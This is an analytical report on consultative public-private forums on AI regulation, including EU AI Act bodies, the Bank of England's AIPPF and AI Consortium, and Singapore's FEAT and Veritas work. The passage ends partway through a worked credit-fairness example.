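# What public-private forums on AI have produced, and who shaped the results

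## What these forums are and how to tell whether they mattered

A consultative forum is a body that a public authority convenes or mandates so that outsiders can advise on policy or draft it. The authority keeps the final decision. Ministries have long used such bodies for medicines, food safety and banking, and since the late 2010s for artificial intelligence. The Bank of England has run two AI forums, and Singapore's central bank has built consortia with financial and technology firms. The US Senate held closed meetings with company heads, researchers and campaigners, and the US government attached a consortium to its AI safety institute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed an expert group, organised the drafting of a code for advanced AI models and asked the European standards bodies for technical standards. Taiwan convened a citizens' assembly on AI-made scam advertisements.

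Several of these depend on the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems (such as software that rates people's creditworthiness), and places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). The bans and the duties on model providers already apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

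### Why authorities consult, and what can go wrong

Officials consult firms on AI mainly because the firms know things that officials do not. In a policy brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute, von Knebel notes that private-sector pay makes it hard for regulators to recruit specialists, and that some risks may be foreseeable only to people close to the newest systems. Rules also need acceptance, especially when they are voluntary, because a voluntary code has no effect if no company signs it. Both motives appear in the recital (an explanatory paragraph) that introduces the AI Act's codes of practice, which the European Commission publishes on its *Recital 116* page. It calls for codes that reflect the state of the art and take account of diverse perspectives.

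People outside the firms hope for more. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 public and non-profit organisations and found five reasons for involving affected people: to rebalance decision power, to understand the setting in which a system will operate, to anticipate risks, to build understanding and trust, and to allow public scrutiny. The documents express hopes, mostly about how companies build AI systems. A forum that collects expertise well may do nothing to rebalance power.

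Commentators warn most often of capture, in which a public process comes to serve the interests of the firms it is meant to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the theory to the economist George Stigler, who held that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The paper argues that AI is especially vulnerable because the technology changes quickly, the firms know more than the regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, calls a policy captured only if it runs against the public interest and industry influence caused it. By that definition, the presence of many company lawyers is not enough to show capture, and a bad rule that officials wrote on their own does not count.

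The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, the experts named 14 different goals for regulation. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point. The majority worried about weak regulation or none, rather than the heavy licensing that Stigler expected incumbents to seek against newcomers. The experts named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy in 13. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so these are industry outsiders' judgements.

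### Five kinds of forum

An advisory group has appointed members, meets periodically and gives opinions. The AI Act created one, the Advisory Forum, for its own implementation. The rules, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 67*, require a public annual report and a balanced membership across industry, small firms, academia and civil society (non-profit groups such as consumer bodies, trade unions and rights organisations). The Commission picked 174 members from more than 700 applicants, according to its page *AI Advisory Forum*. The forum also has five permanent members, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, or FRA (2026), which announced the first meeting for 19 June 2026. Applications had closed in September 2025. Between those dates, a group of organisations complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the Commission's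 AI Office had not explained the timetable or the selection despite several requests.

In a consortium, organisations join a project for a time and contribute staff, data or test cases, usually to produce shared methods or guidance. Since the members do the work, those that can commit skilled people for months tend to shape it more than those that can offer only a few hours.

In an open drafting process, drafters write a text, a large number of participants comment on it, and the drafters revise it over several rounds. For the EU's code on general-purpose AI, the European Commission (2024) invited model providers, firms that build on their models, civil society, rightsholders and academics to apply, and planned several rounds of drafting by April 2025. The AI Act had already limited this openness by giving these groups different roles. Article 56(3), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu,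 lets the AI Office invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process".

Standards committees write technical specifications, normally by consensus among experts. Lawmakers like them because the statute can stay general while specialists fill in the detail. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) accept that this has real advantages, but they worry about leaving committees to settle disputes about values, such as what counts as a fair system. The AI Act requires "appropriate" handling of the data behind high-risk systems, including checks for bias, and leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The experts can decide what is fair themselves, though they arguably lack the authority, or they can seek agreement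 among parties with opposed interests, who may never reach one.

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose residents by lot, usually with some balancing by age, sex and region. Members hear briefings, discuss the issue and make recommendations. They speak for themselves rather than for an employer, which removes one route for capture. The organisers' choice of question and briefing material therefore matters more.

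### From minutes to law

The texts that come out of such bodies differ greatly in force. From weakest to strongest:

| Output | What it is | What follows for a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A record of who met and what they discussed | Nothing |
| Report | Findings or advice in the forum's name | Nothing |
| Guidance | The authority's account of how it reads the rules or what it regards as good practice | No direct penalty, though a supervisor may ask for reasons |
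| Code of practice | A voluntary text under the AI Act that model providers can sign to show how they meet its duties | The firm must show compliance in another way |
| Harmonised standard | A technical standard that a European body writes at the Commission's request and that the EU cites in its Official Journal | The firm must show compliance in another way and loses a legal advantage |
| Law | Binding rules | Penalties |

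The advantage in the fifth row is the presumption of conformity. Article 40(1) of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, presumes that a system or model that conforms to a cited standard meets the requirements that standard covers. A regulator who disagrees has to make the case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, states that codes of practice carry no such presumption and have "limited legal effect". For that reason, it removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal implementing act. Providers may still rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate.

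The ranking is by legal force, which is not the same as consequence. Even a report can supply the structure of a later statute. Delays in writing standards can also change the law. The amendment cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as grounds for moving the high-risk dates.

### Six facts about any forum

Most of what an outsider can establish about a forum comes down to six facts.

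1. Who chose the members and the agenda. Control over the questions can matter more than anything said in answer to them, and it leaves few traces.
2. Who sat, and who paid for them. A company's representative attends on salary. A volunteer from a patients' group may be giving up a day's wages, and a researcher may hold a grant from a firm across the table.
3. Who held the pen, that is, wrote the draft on which the others could only comment. The drafter chooses the starting point and decides which comments amount to a consensus.
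4. What the forum or the authority published, including dissent. If the only public record is a joint summary, nobody outside can tell agreement from exhaustion.
5. Whether the authority had a duty to respond, meaning an obligation to state publicly what it did with the advice and why.
6. What legal effect the output had, on the scale from minutes to law.

A duty to respond to comments gives outsiders a record they can use in arguing their case, but it does not guarantee a change in the text. US federal agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule before they issue the final one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes research by a scholar named Love, who found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject. Love's explanation is that the citations protect the rule in court while leaving the agency's freedom intact.

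### Tracing influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) follows earlier work in defining influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. It compares three ways to detect influence. Researchers can trace the steps from a group's demand to the decision, using documents and interviews. They can ask participants and observers who had influence. Or they can measure how close the outcome came to each group's wishes.

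Each method has a characteristic error. Following the chain tends to understate influence because it misses what happens in private conversations. Asking people measures reputations, which vary with who is asked. Dür reports that on European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain of the power of business, while business lobbyists complain of the power of non-governmental organisations. Measuring closeness tends to overstate influence, since a group can get what it wanted for unrelated reasons. Dür advises combining methods, which is usually feasible for a forum with a written output.

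The researcher compares the last version of the text from before the forum with the first version from after it, noting for each difference who had asked for it and whether it adds a duty, removes one or only rewords it. The forum may not have caused a change that a participant asked for. A new minister may have wanted the same change, or a company may have obtained it by phone, outside the forum. A group whose requests all failed may still have had influence by blocking something worse that another group wanted. Nobody can observe what the authority would have done without the forum, but a leaked early draft or an official's speech from before the first meeting can give a good indication.

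Counting participants or accepted requests can hide who shaped a forum's results. In an invented example, an authority publishes draft rules for AI models and convenes a forum of 50 people, 35 from consumer groups and 15 from companies. Each side submits 100 requests, and the authority accepts 30 from each. The consumer groups dominated by headcount, while uptake, the share of a group's requests that appear in the later text, was 30 per cent for both sides. But the consumer groups' 30 successes corrected wording, such as clarifying a definition, repairing a cross-reference and replacing "customers" with "users". The companies' 30 removed duties, including the outside audit before release and the obligation to report accidents. Comparing the two versions of the rules would show that the companies gained more.

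Dür similarly points out that a group that wins on 20 per cent of issues looks weak, even if those were the only issues it cared about and it therefore got everything it wanted.

Suppose a memo in the invented case shows that, a month before the first meeting, the authority had already decided to drop the audit. The companies gain just as much, but the forum did not cause the gain. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the general rule that a match between a policy and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

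### Deliberation and legitimation

Scholars asked whether consultation gives people real influence well before anyone consulted on AI. The classic text, Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), is about US urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. It arranges participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein classes the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation, and the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as "tokenism". Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, transfer power. Consultation alone gives officials proof that they went through the motions of involving the public, while placation lets citizens advise but leaves the powerful with the right to decide.

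By that measure, nearly every consultative forum sits at placation or below, because the authority by definition keeps the decision. The ladder therefore does little to distinguish one such forum from another. It also assumes that the people officials consult are powerless, but an AI company in an advisory group is hardly powerless. Arnstein's examples are more helpful than the rungs. In New Haven, officials ran a meeting of 300 residents from the stage and asked for a show of hands on each item of a plan, such as a health clinic. An observer likened this to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners believed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Both were consultations, but the plan changed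 only in Denver.

Later research examines what makes a decision legitimate to the people it governs. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) credits the political scientist Fritz Scharpf with two criteria: input legitimacy, which rests on citizens' participation and a government's responsiveness to them, and output legitimacy, which rests on results. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which rests on the quality of the process in between: whether policy-makers are accountable and proceedings are transparent, inclusive and open. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* describes these as government by, for and with the people, respectively. In this account, good results may make up for limited participation. A good process can't make up for bad results or missing participation, but a bad process can discredit both results and participation.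 A well-run forum therefore has some value, but that doesn't establish whether the rule that followed was good.

Deliberation is discussion in which participants give reasons and the text can change because of them. Legitimation is the use of a forum to make it look as if an authority consulted people on a decision when the discussion could not have changed it. Deliberation is more likely if the authority had not committed itself when the members met, if changes in the draft follow arguments on the record, especially those from people with no other leverage, and if the authority answered the advice it rejected. Legitimation is more likely if the authority had already announced the decision, if the disputed point never reached the agenda, or if officials later defend the policy by citing how many organisations attended.

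The outcome alone doesn't show whether a forum mattered. An authority can hear a good argument, answer it properly and leave its draft unchanged. It can also accept a hundred amendments to the wording around a decision it would never have reopened. In some forums, members argue in earnest over how to test a model and their arguments change the text, but a minister has already decided elsewhere that the tests will be voluntary.

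## The Bank of England's two AI forums, 2020 to 2026

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). A separate regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. In July 2019 the Bank announced that it and the FCA would run a forum on AI. The Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum (AIPPF) met four times between 12 October 2020 and 1 October 2021, according to the FCA's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* page, and the regulators published its final report on 17 February 2022. Its successor, the AI Consortium, has been meeting since May 2025.

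Both forums are advisory groups. The regulators chose the members, who met every few months, and the regulators made all the decisions. In May 2023, between the two forums, the PRA issued principles on how banks should manage their models, including AI models. These principles are the closest thing UK banks have to an AI rule, and they came fifteen months after the first forum asked for something very similar. The documents suggest that the forum had much less influence on them than this timing might imply.

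### A forum for people who work with AI

The regulators invited applications in January 2020. According to the terms of reference of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum*, they planned to choose about 15 people and looked for applicants whose organisations used or developed AI "at scale or in a significant way". More than 100 people applied. The regulators chose 21 after consulting an independent adviser to the PRA, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022).

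According to the membership list of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum*, ten of the 21 members worked for banks, insurers, card networks or an asset manager. Nine came from technology or data companies, including two from Amazon's cloud business. The other two were from University College London and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

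No listed member represented customers or employees. Under the terms, members could come from charities, non-governmental organisations and think tanks. But debt-advice charities rarely run AI at scale, so the selection criterion would have counted against any that applied.

The terms also fixed three topics: data, model risk and governance. They left out data privacy because it is the responsibility of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, which attended as an observer. Members could suggest items for a meeting, but the two co-chairs, one from each regulator, made the final decision. The meetings and the workshops held between them all took place online.

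The members' central finding was that most risks of AI in finance are not new. Banks have used statistical models for decades and already worry about model risk, meaning losses from a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. In the members' view, AI changes the scale, speed and complexity involved.

Their best example concerns models that keep learning from live data. A bank must normally re-approve a model after a material change. If the model adjusts itself a little every day, no single adjustment looks material, but after a year the bank may be running a model quite different from the one it approved. Members compared this to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. They added that firms sometimes set the threshold for a material change high, because re-approval is slow and expensive and nobody had defined the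 term.

They wanted firms to know where their data came from, especially when a supplier had provided it. On governance, they favoured a central body in each firm to set standards, with each business area responsible for the results of the models it uses.

In the report, members listed financial exclusion among the risks, since a model can shut people out of credit or insurance. They thought firms should tell customers when a model automates a decision, and perhaps which factors counted most. The group gave customers a fair amount of attention even though it had no consumer members, but practitioners were deciding how much a customer needs to know.

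The members' requests to the regulators were modest. They wanted the regulators to explain how existing rules apply to AI, using case studies and without being too prescriptive. They thought the Bank and the FCA should identify the riskiest uses and consider model risk rules like SR11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance. They also recommended that future forums include civil society and suggested an industry consortium to develop common solutions and standards.

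The forum's work did not bind any regulator. The report's opening pages attribute everything except the foreword and one introductory section to the members, who took part in a personal capacity, and warn readers not to treat the forum's work as an indication of future policy. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021) begins with the same warning. While the report was still in draft, Shameek Kundu, a member from the AI firm Truera, said its recommendations were not expected to become a binding framework, according to WatersTechnology's *UK regulatory consultation hopes to bridge gaps in AI adoption*.

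Lawyers read the report less literally. A week after it was published, the law firm Simmons & Simmons told clients in *BoE and FCA Artificial Intelligence Forum Final Report* (2022) that the document "reflects expectations of best practice". A cautious compliance officer might well act on that despite the disclaimer. The report may therefore have had some effect inside firms, but this is very hard to measure.

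### A discussion paper and a summary of replies

The regulators made one firm promise, in the foreword, to publish a discussion paper later in 2022. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly issued that paper, *DP5/22* (2022), on 11 October. According to PwC's *UK regulators explore Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), it aimed to respond to the forum's report and collect further views on the risks of AI and how existing rules apply to it.

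UK regulators publish a discussion paper when they are still deciding whether to propose anything, and a formal consultation with draft text follows only if they decide to. This paper received 54 responses, nearly a quarter of them from trade bodies and about a fifth from banks. The regulators summarised the responses in a feedback statement, FS2/23, in October 2023.

Respondents saw little use in a regulatory definition of AI. They asked for guidance that the regulators would keep up to date, with examples of good practice, and for better coordination between regulators. The feedback statement contained no policy proposals and did not indicate any future ones.

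Three years after the forum first met, the follow-up process that the regulators had publicly laid out had ended in a summary of opinions. The problem was that the discussion was not tied to any decision, so even a very good argument had no decision to influence. I would hesitate to call this legitimation, because the regulators had not made up their minds, as they said repeatedly, and so had no prior decision for the forum to justify.

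### Where the model risk principles came from

Meanwhile the PRA was writing the text that mattered. On 21 June 2022, four months after the forum's report and well before the discussion paper, it published draft principles in *CP6/22* (2022). The final version, *SS1/23* (2023), followed on 17 May 2023 and took effect a year later. It is a supervisory statement, which sets out what the PRA expects but is not a binding rule, so it has the status of guidance.

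Two of the five principles are that a bank should keep an inventory of its models and rank them by risk, and that its board should approve a model risk policy and make a senior manager accountable for it. The other three cover careful development and testing, checks by people independent of the developers, and procedures for when a model underperforms. The principles apply to AI to the same extent that they apply to models in general.

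The PRA's stated reasons for the new principles would have applied even if the forum had never met, although the PRA appeared to be doing what the forum had asked for. It had already issued model risk principles for stress testing in April 2018. A review later that year found that banks needed to improve in several areas, in some cases substantially, and that boards understood too little. The PRA saw further weak practice when banks applied to use their own models for capital calculations, and again when they estimated loan losses under IFRS 9, an accounting standard. It described the new principles as in line with SR11-7. Four months is also a short time to write such a detailed draft from scratch.

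The PRA's consultation paper mentions the forum once, in a footnote that cites the AIPPF report for a list of what makes AI models riskier: speed, opacity, complexity, continuous learning and the use of large or unstructured datasets. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), which explains the final text, does not credit the forum with anything.

The case for a larger influence rests on three overlaps, one of which is the definition of a model. Under SR11-7, a model produces "quantitative estimates". The PRA's definition also includes qualitative outputs, so it covers systems such as those that recommend products to customers. The glossary of the forum's report likewise describes a model as turning data into "quantitative or qualitative outputs". This difference matters because it determines which systems a bank must control. But the PRA explained its broader definition by the growing complexity of models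 and the example of foreign regulators, including Japan's Financial Services Agency in November 2021, and the glossary carries a warning that it does not indicate regulatory definitions.

The PRA also shared the forum's concern about models that change a little at a time, and wanted banks to manage the risk that small recalibrations would add up to a material change that nobody had tested. The draft had a separate clause on models that recalibrate themselves. After some respondents objected that constant retesting would take too much computing, the PRA merged that clause into a general one on model changes.

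The last overlap is Victoria Saporta of the Bank, who co-chaired the forum's workshops and signed the September 2021 letter to banks that the PRA later cited as evidence of poor practice on loan-loss models. She could easily have carried ideas from one role to the other, but nothing in the published record shows that she did.

The forum probably helped the PRA describe the risks of AI, and it may have encouraged the wider definition. But the principles are based on older model risk rules and on what supervisors had found in banks.

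The forum looks weaker still when compared with the formal consultation. The PRA received 26 responses, 11 of which answered its question about AI. The law required it to consider the responses and publish a reply, so anyone can see what happened to them. Respondents thought the escalation procedures too prescriptive, and the PRA deleted three clauses. They also found the accountable senior manager's duties too prescriptive and partly ambiguous, so the PRA reworded them and clarified that a bank may appoint more than one such manager. The PRA also allowed subsidiaries to rely on their parent group's checks under certain conditions. None of the main changes it listed added a duty, and it expected some of them to reduce costs for firms.

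Several respondents questioned the inclusion of qualitative outputs, but the PRA kept them. The largest change was to the scope, and it had little to do with respondents' arguments. The draft covered all UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, while the final version covers only firms approved to calculate capital requirements using their own models. The PRA explained that it had not yet settled its definition of a smaller, "simpler-regime" firm. Insurers, two of whose employees sat on the forum, were outside the scope from the start.

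### The Consortium's members and rules

The Bank advertised for members of a successor body in autumn 2024 and launched it on 2 May 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium* page. The forum had suggested an industry consortium that would develop solutions and set standards, which would have been closer to the arrangement between Singapore's central bank and its industry consortia. The new body is also called a consortium, but in practice it is another advisory group. It meets roughly every quarter, and small workshops of members study particular subjects in between.

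In its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium membership call for interest*, the Bank of England required applicants to have first-hand professional experience of working with AI, and again included non-governmental organisations and think tanks among the sectors it invited. The Bank sought about 30 members. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June list 26, of whom 20 attended and six sent apologies. The table compares them with the members of the first forum. It counts Experian and Bloomberg, which sell data and software to the financial industry, as data companies.

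| Members' background | AIPPF | Consortium, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, insurers, payment and market firms | 10 | 14 |
| Technology and data companies | 9 | 6 |
| Universities and research institutes | 2 | 3 |
| Trade bodies | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 0 | 2 |
| Consumer groups and trade unions | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 26 |

The trade body is techUK, which represents technology companies. Both independent members worked in finance when the Consortium began. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for the launch meeting list one under Revolut, a financial technology firm, and the other under Schroders, an asset manager. Most job titles in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* belong to people who run data, technology or model risk departments, and none suggests a role representing consumers or staff.

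The regulators did not follow the first forum's advice to bring in civil society. The call for interest was open to such groups, and the Bank has not published a breakdown of who applied. But members are unpaid, and they are expected to prepare for four meetings a year and do most workshop tasks between meetings, which is easier for a salaried bank executive than for someone at a small charity.

In the regulators' defence, the FCA, which co-chairs the Consortium, has a legal objective of protecting consumers, and the data protection regulator observes the meetings. But a regulator chairing a discussion is there to listen, and it can't supply the testimony of someone who was refused a loan by a bank's model.

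In its published terms of reference for the Consortium, the Bank of England asks members to act in a personal capacity and to share the perspective of "their constituency as a whole" rather than their employer's. This must be difficult for some members. The member from Amazon Web Services, for example, is its head of public policy for financial services, whose job is to put the company's case to authorities.

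Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets risk managers admit a problem without embarrassing their employer. The minutes, which the Bank has tended to publish about two months after each meeting, therefore attribute everything to "members" or "one member". Microsoft and Amazon Web Services both have seats, and one workshop has been studying the financial sector's dependence on a few AI suppliers. Outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, the two suppliers' employees said about it.

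Under its terms, the Consortium has no decision-making capacity and the regulators have "no obligation" to act on its discussions. The minutes repeat the earlier warning against reading anything as a sign of future policy. The terms of its predecessor, the AIPPF, required a public document at the end, but the Bank and the FCA did not expect to publish what the Consortium's workshops produced. Members could publish findings themselves with the regulators' prior permission.

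### Four workshops

Sarah Breeden, the Bank deputy governor who co-chairs the Consortium, said at its launch that it was designed to be "member-led". A member proposes a workshop, the co-chairs and their staff check that it is in scope and feasible, and the membership then has to agree. At the launch, members raised biased credit scoring and AI-driven fraud as well as threats to financial stability. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for the second meeting, in October 2025, list four workshops: reliance on a few AI suppliers, unusual or "edge" uses, the explainability of generative AI, and AI-accelerated contagion in markets. All four address problems that firms and supervisors have with AI, and neither credit scoring nor fraud got its own workshop.

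By June 2026 all four had nearly finished. The explainability workshop came closest to asking for a change in the regulators' expectations. Generative AI systems often fall into the high-risk class under SS1/23, which the workshop thought could make it hard to apply controls proportionately. It suggested that firms take account of mitigating factors, backed by strong governance and clear limits on what the system may do. It also wanted firms to manage the risk of the whole AI system, including how its models and other components interact, and to test both the system and its parts.

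One member questioned whether complexity alone should put a system in a higher class. The member said that firms have plenty of experience with complex models, and that the new difficulty is that generative models are unpredictable.

On paper, the workshop was asking for a more lenient classification in exchange for broader testing. The value of that trade would depend on how strict the tests are, which the minutes do not cover.

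The contagion workshop studied how trouble might spread from firm to firm. An outage at a major AI supplier could within minutes affect every firm that depends on it. If firms share a model with the same subtle error, the damage may build up slowly and might show only when someone compares results across firms. The workshop therefore proposed that supervisors ask whether the system as a whole can observe, test and contain AI behaviour, and not only whether each firm can use AI safely. As a starting point, it classified the ways firms might respond.

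Members recommended playing through a crisis in a wargame over trying to forecast one. They were less sure about emergency shut-offs, or kill switches. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members warned in February that switching off a faulty system might also block payments. In June, a member still saw a place for kill switches where customers' AI agents drive mass behaviour, such as a sudden movement of money.

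The workshop on concentration was the most obvious place for a recommendation on regulating suppliers, but it had not made one by June. In October it had listed third-party assurance and minimum standards among its concerns. In June it called for a shared understanding of firms' relationships with AI suppliers, building on an existing industry group for operational resilience, and for programmes to train more people in AI skills, including outside London. Its evidence came partly from a survey that members ran within their own professional network, which suggested that firms had few alternatives for models and computing power. That is plausible, but a survey of members' contacts can't show how dependent the whole sector is.

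The fourth workshop covered novel uses of AI that ordinary controls do not quite fit. Participants gave up on defining an edge case precisely and looked for patterns in how such systems fail. They proposed four steps: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls the firm has prepared in advance. They also suggested that firms voluntarily report on their systems' outputs so that others could see what goes wrong.

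Most of this is advice from practitioners to practitioners, and much of it looks sensible. The members appear to have argued with one another. In February some asked whether AI trading posed any risk that older algorithmic trading did not, and others replied that AI is less predictable and works at a different scale. Readers cannot yet check whether these arguments changed any text, because none is public.

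The co-chairs told members in June that the workshops' results would go into a final publication "later in the year". No such publication appears to have been released by early December 2026. The co-chairs also said that members' contributions would inform a second phase of the Consortium, but the minutes contain no details of what that phase will be, who will sit on it or whether its terms will change.

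In late 2025 the Bank also consulted firms at three roundtables, one each for smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks, and insurers. The Bank of England (2026) reported that most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance, and that several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. But participants complained that traditional checks, which try to establish how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable for generative AI. Some asked the supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice.

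The AIPPF had asked for case studies almost four years earlier, and respondents to both 2022 papers had wanted examples or guidance on best practice. The Bank could now point to slides the PRA published in November 2025, with its observations on how firms were applying SS1/23 to AI.

### Pressure from Parliament

The regulators' reluctance to write AI rules suited most of the firms in the forums, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee objected. In January 2026 the committee, which scrutinises the Treasury (the finance ministry), the Bank and the FCA, accused all three of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers must answer for. It also called for AI-specific stress tests and urged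 the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties, which would bring them under the regulators' direct oversight.

These demands went well beyond anything either forum had proposed. The difference is particularly clear on suppliers, where the MPs wanted regulators to use legal powers, while participants in the Consortium's workshop wanted better information and more training.

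The committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April 2026, according to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow. The Treasury agreed with the MPs that safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities for consumers and the economy, and it acknowledged the risks. The MPs received these replies in under three months because Parliament's committees expect a formal answer to their reports, whereas no one is obliged to answer the Consortium.

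On 28 January, however, the government asked the Bank and the PRA for a plan to help enable safe AI-driven innovation, and for annual reports on how their supervision supports innovation and growth. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) lists what the Bank offered in return: AI as a supervisory priority for 2026, a new edition of its survey of firms, and a report from the Consortium. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) adds that the Bank planned to refine its approach to model risk that year.

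The survey takes place every two years and was due anyway, but the Consortium's terms of reference had not provided for a report. Members had talked about producing reports as early as their first meeting, so the idea may have been theirs. But officials who needed something to show ministers and MPs may instead have turned a set of internal papers into a public commitment. The refinements on model risk are the first text that the Consortium could visibly influence. If the PRA were to let mitigating factors lower the risk class of a generative AI system, the June minutes would show that members had asked for it.

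The government has also drawn on the Consortium's members. On 20 January 2026, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan became the government's AI Champions for financial services. Rees had sat on both forums, and the Consortium's launch minutes had listed Dhawan under Lloyds Banking Group. HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Champions Terms of Reference* describes the role, which is voluntary. For these two, membership went along with a closer relationship to ministers, and comparing texts would not reveal that kind of access.

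The FCA launched its own review of AI in retail financial services in January 2026, led by Sheldon Mills, who had co-chaired the first forum for part of its life. The review reported in July and, according to A&O Shearman (2026), left unchanged both the senior managers regime, which makes named executives accountable, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm expected the FCA to clarify how the two apply to autonomous AI, and to publish on good and poor practice before the end of the year. The FCA was also to review which activities need its authorisation.

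That publication would partly meet the MPs' demand for guidance, and by their deadline. The timing suggests that the committee influenced the regulators more than either forum did, though the evidence is far from conclusive. The FCA launched its review in the same month as the MPs' report, probably too soon for the report to have caused it, although the committee's inquiry had been under way for much of the previous year. Firms had been asking for examples of good practice since 2022, and the PRA had begun to supply some before the MPs reported. The MPs' clearest gain was that three authorities had to explain themselves in public. But the regulators were still relying on existing rules in the summer of 2026, as most of the firms they consulted had advised.

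## Singapore's central bank and its industry consortia

Unlike its British counterparts, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) wrote guidelines specifically for AI. MAS is both the central bank and the supervisor of Singapore's banks, insurers and securities firms. It finalised the guidelines on 7 October 2026. They have much the same force as the PRA's principles on model risk. A firm that ignores them commits no offence and pays no fine, but MAS can count this against it when assessing its risk.

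Eight years of joint work with companies preceded the guidelines. In 2018 MAS and an industry committee wrote the FEAT principles, on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. A consortium called Veritas then turned the principles into tests and software, and another, Project MindForge, wrote manuals on managing AI risk. The published texts suggest that MAS took most of the guidelines' structure from its own inspections of banks rather than from this joint work, and that the companies had more say over the tests and manuals that firms will use to follow the guidelines.

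### Fourteen principles and a piece of software

MAS issued 14 FEAT principles, as the law firm Linklaters notes. Under the fairness principles, a firm's AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups without justification, and the firm should be able to justify using personal attributes, such as age or sex, as inputs. Other principles let customers ask for an explanation and appeal, and make a firm accountable for the models it buys as well as those it builds.

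The principles left firms to decide how large a gap between groups amounts to systematic disadvantage and what would justify such a gap.

MAS announced Veritas in November 2019 to work on such questions, and by 2023 the consortium had about 30 members. They included banks such as HSBC, Standard Chartered and Singapore's UOB, insurers such as AXA and Swiss Re, and the consulting firms Accenture and EY. Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit research body, helped write the fairness method. No consumer association or trade union was a member.

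The consortium published its fairness method in January 2021, with credit scoring and marketing as the first uses. A bank applies the method to a credit-scoring model in five steps.

1. The bank writes down what the model is for and who might lose out. It names the personal attributes it will check and the harm that worries it, such as refusing people who would have repaid.
2. It examines the data and the model for unintended bias. Old lending records may contain few young borrowers, for example, or reflect the habits of past loan officers.
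3. It measures disadvantage by running the model on past cases and comparing the results for each group. It also works out how much accuracy it would lose by narrowing any gap.
4. It justifies each personal attribute that the model uses. One way is to remove the attribute, run the model again and see what happens to accuracy and to the gap.
5. It sets up monitoring, so that staff notice if the gap widens after launch.

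The consortium's open-source software automates most of the measuring. The user supplies the model's decisions, the actual outcomes and the attributes to check, and sets a minimum acceptable ratio between groups. The user also states whether the main concern is fair treatment of eligible applicants or broad inclusion, and the software chooses a measure to match.

That choice can determine the result. For example, a hypothetical bank tests its model on 2,000 past applicants and knows which of them could repay.

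| | Aged 30 and over | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Able to repay | 900 | 600 |
| Approved, of those able to repay | 810 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
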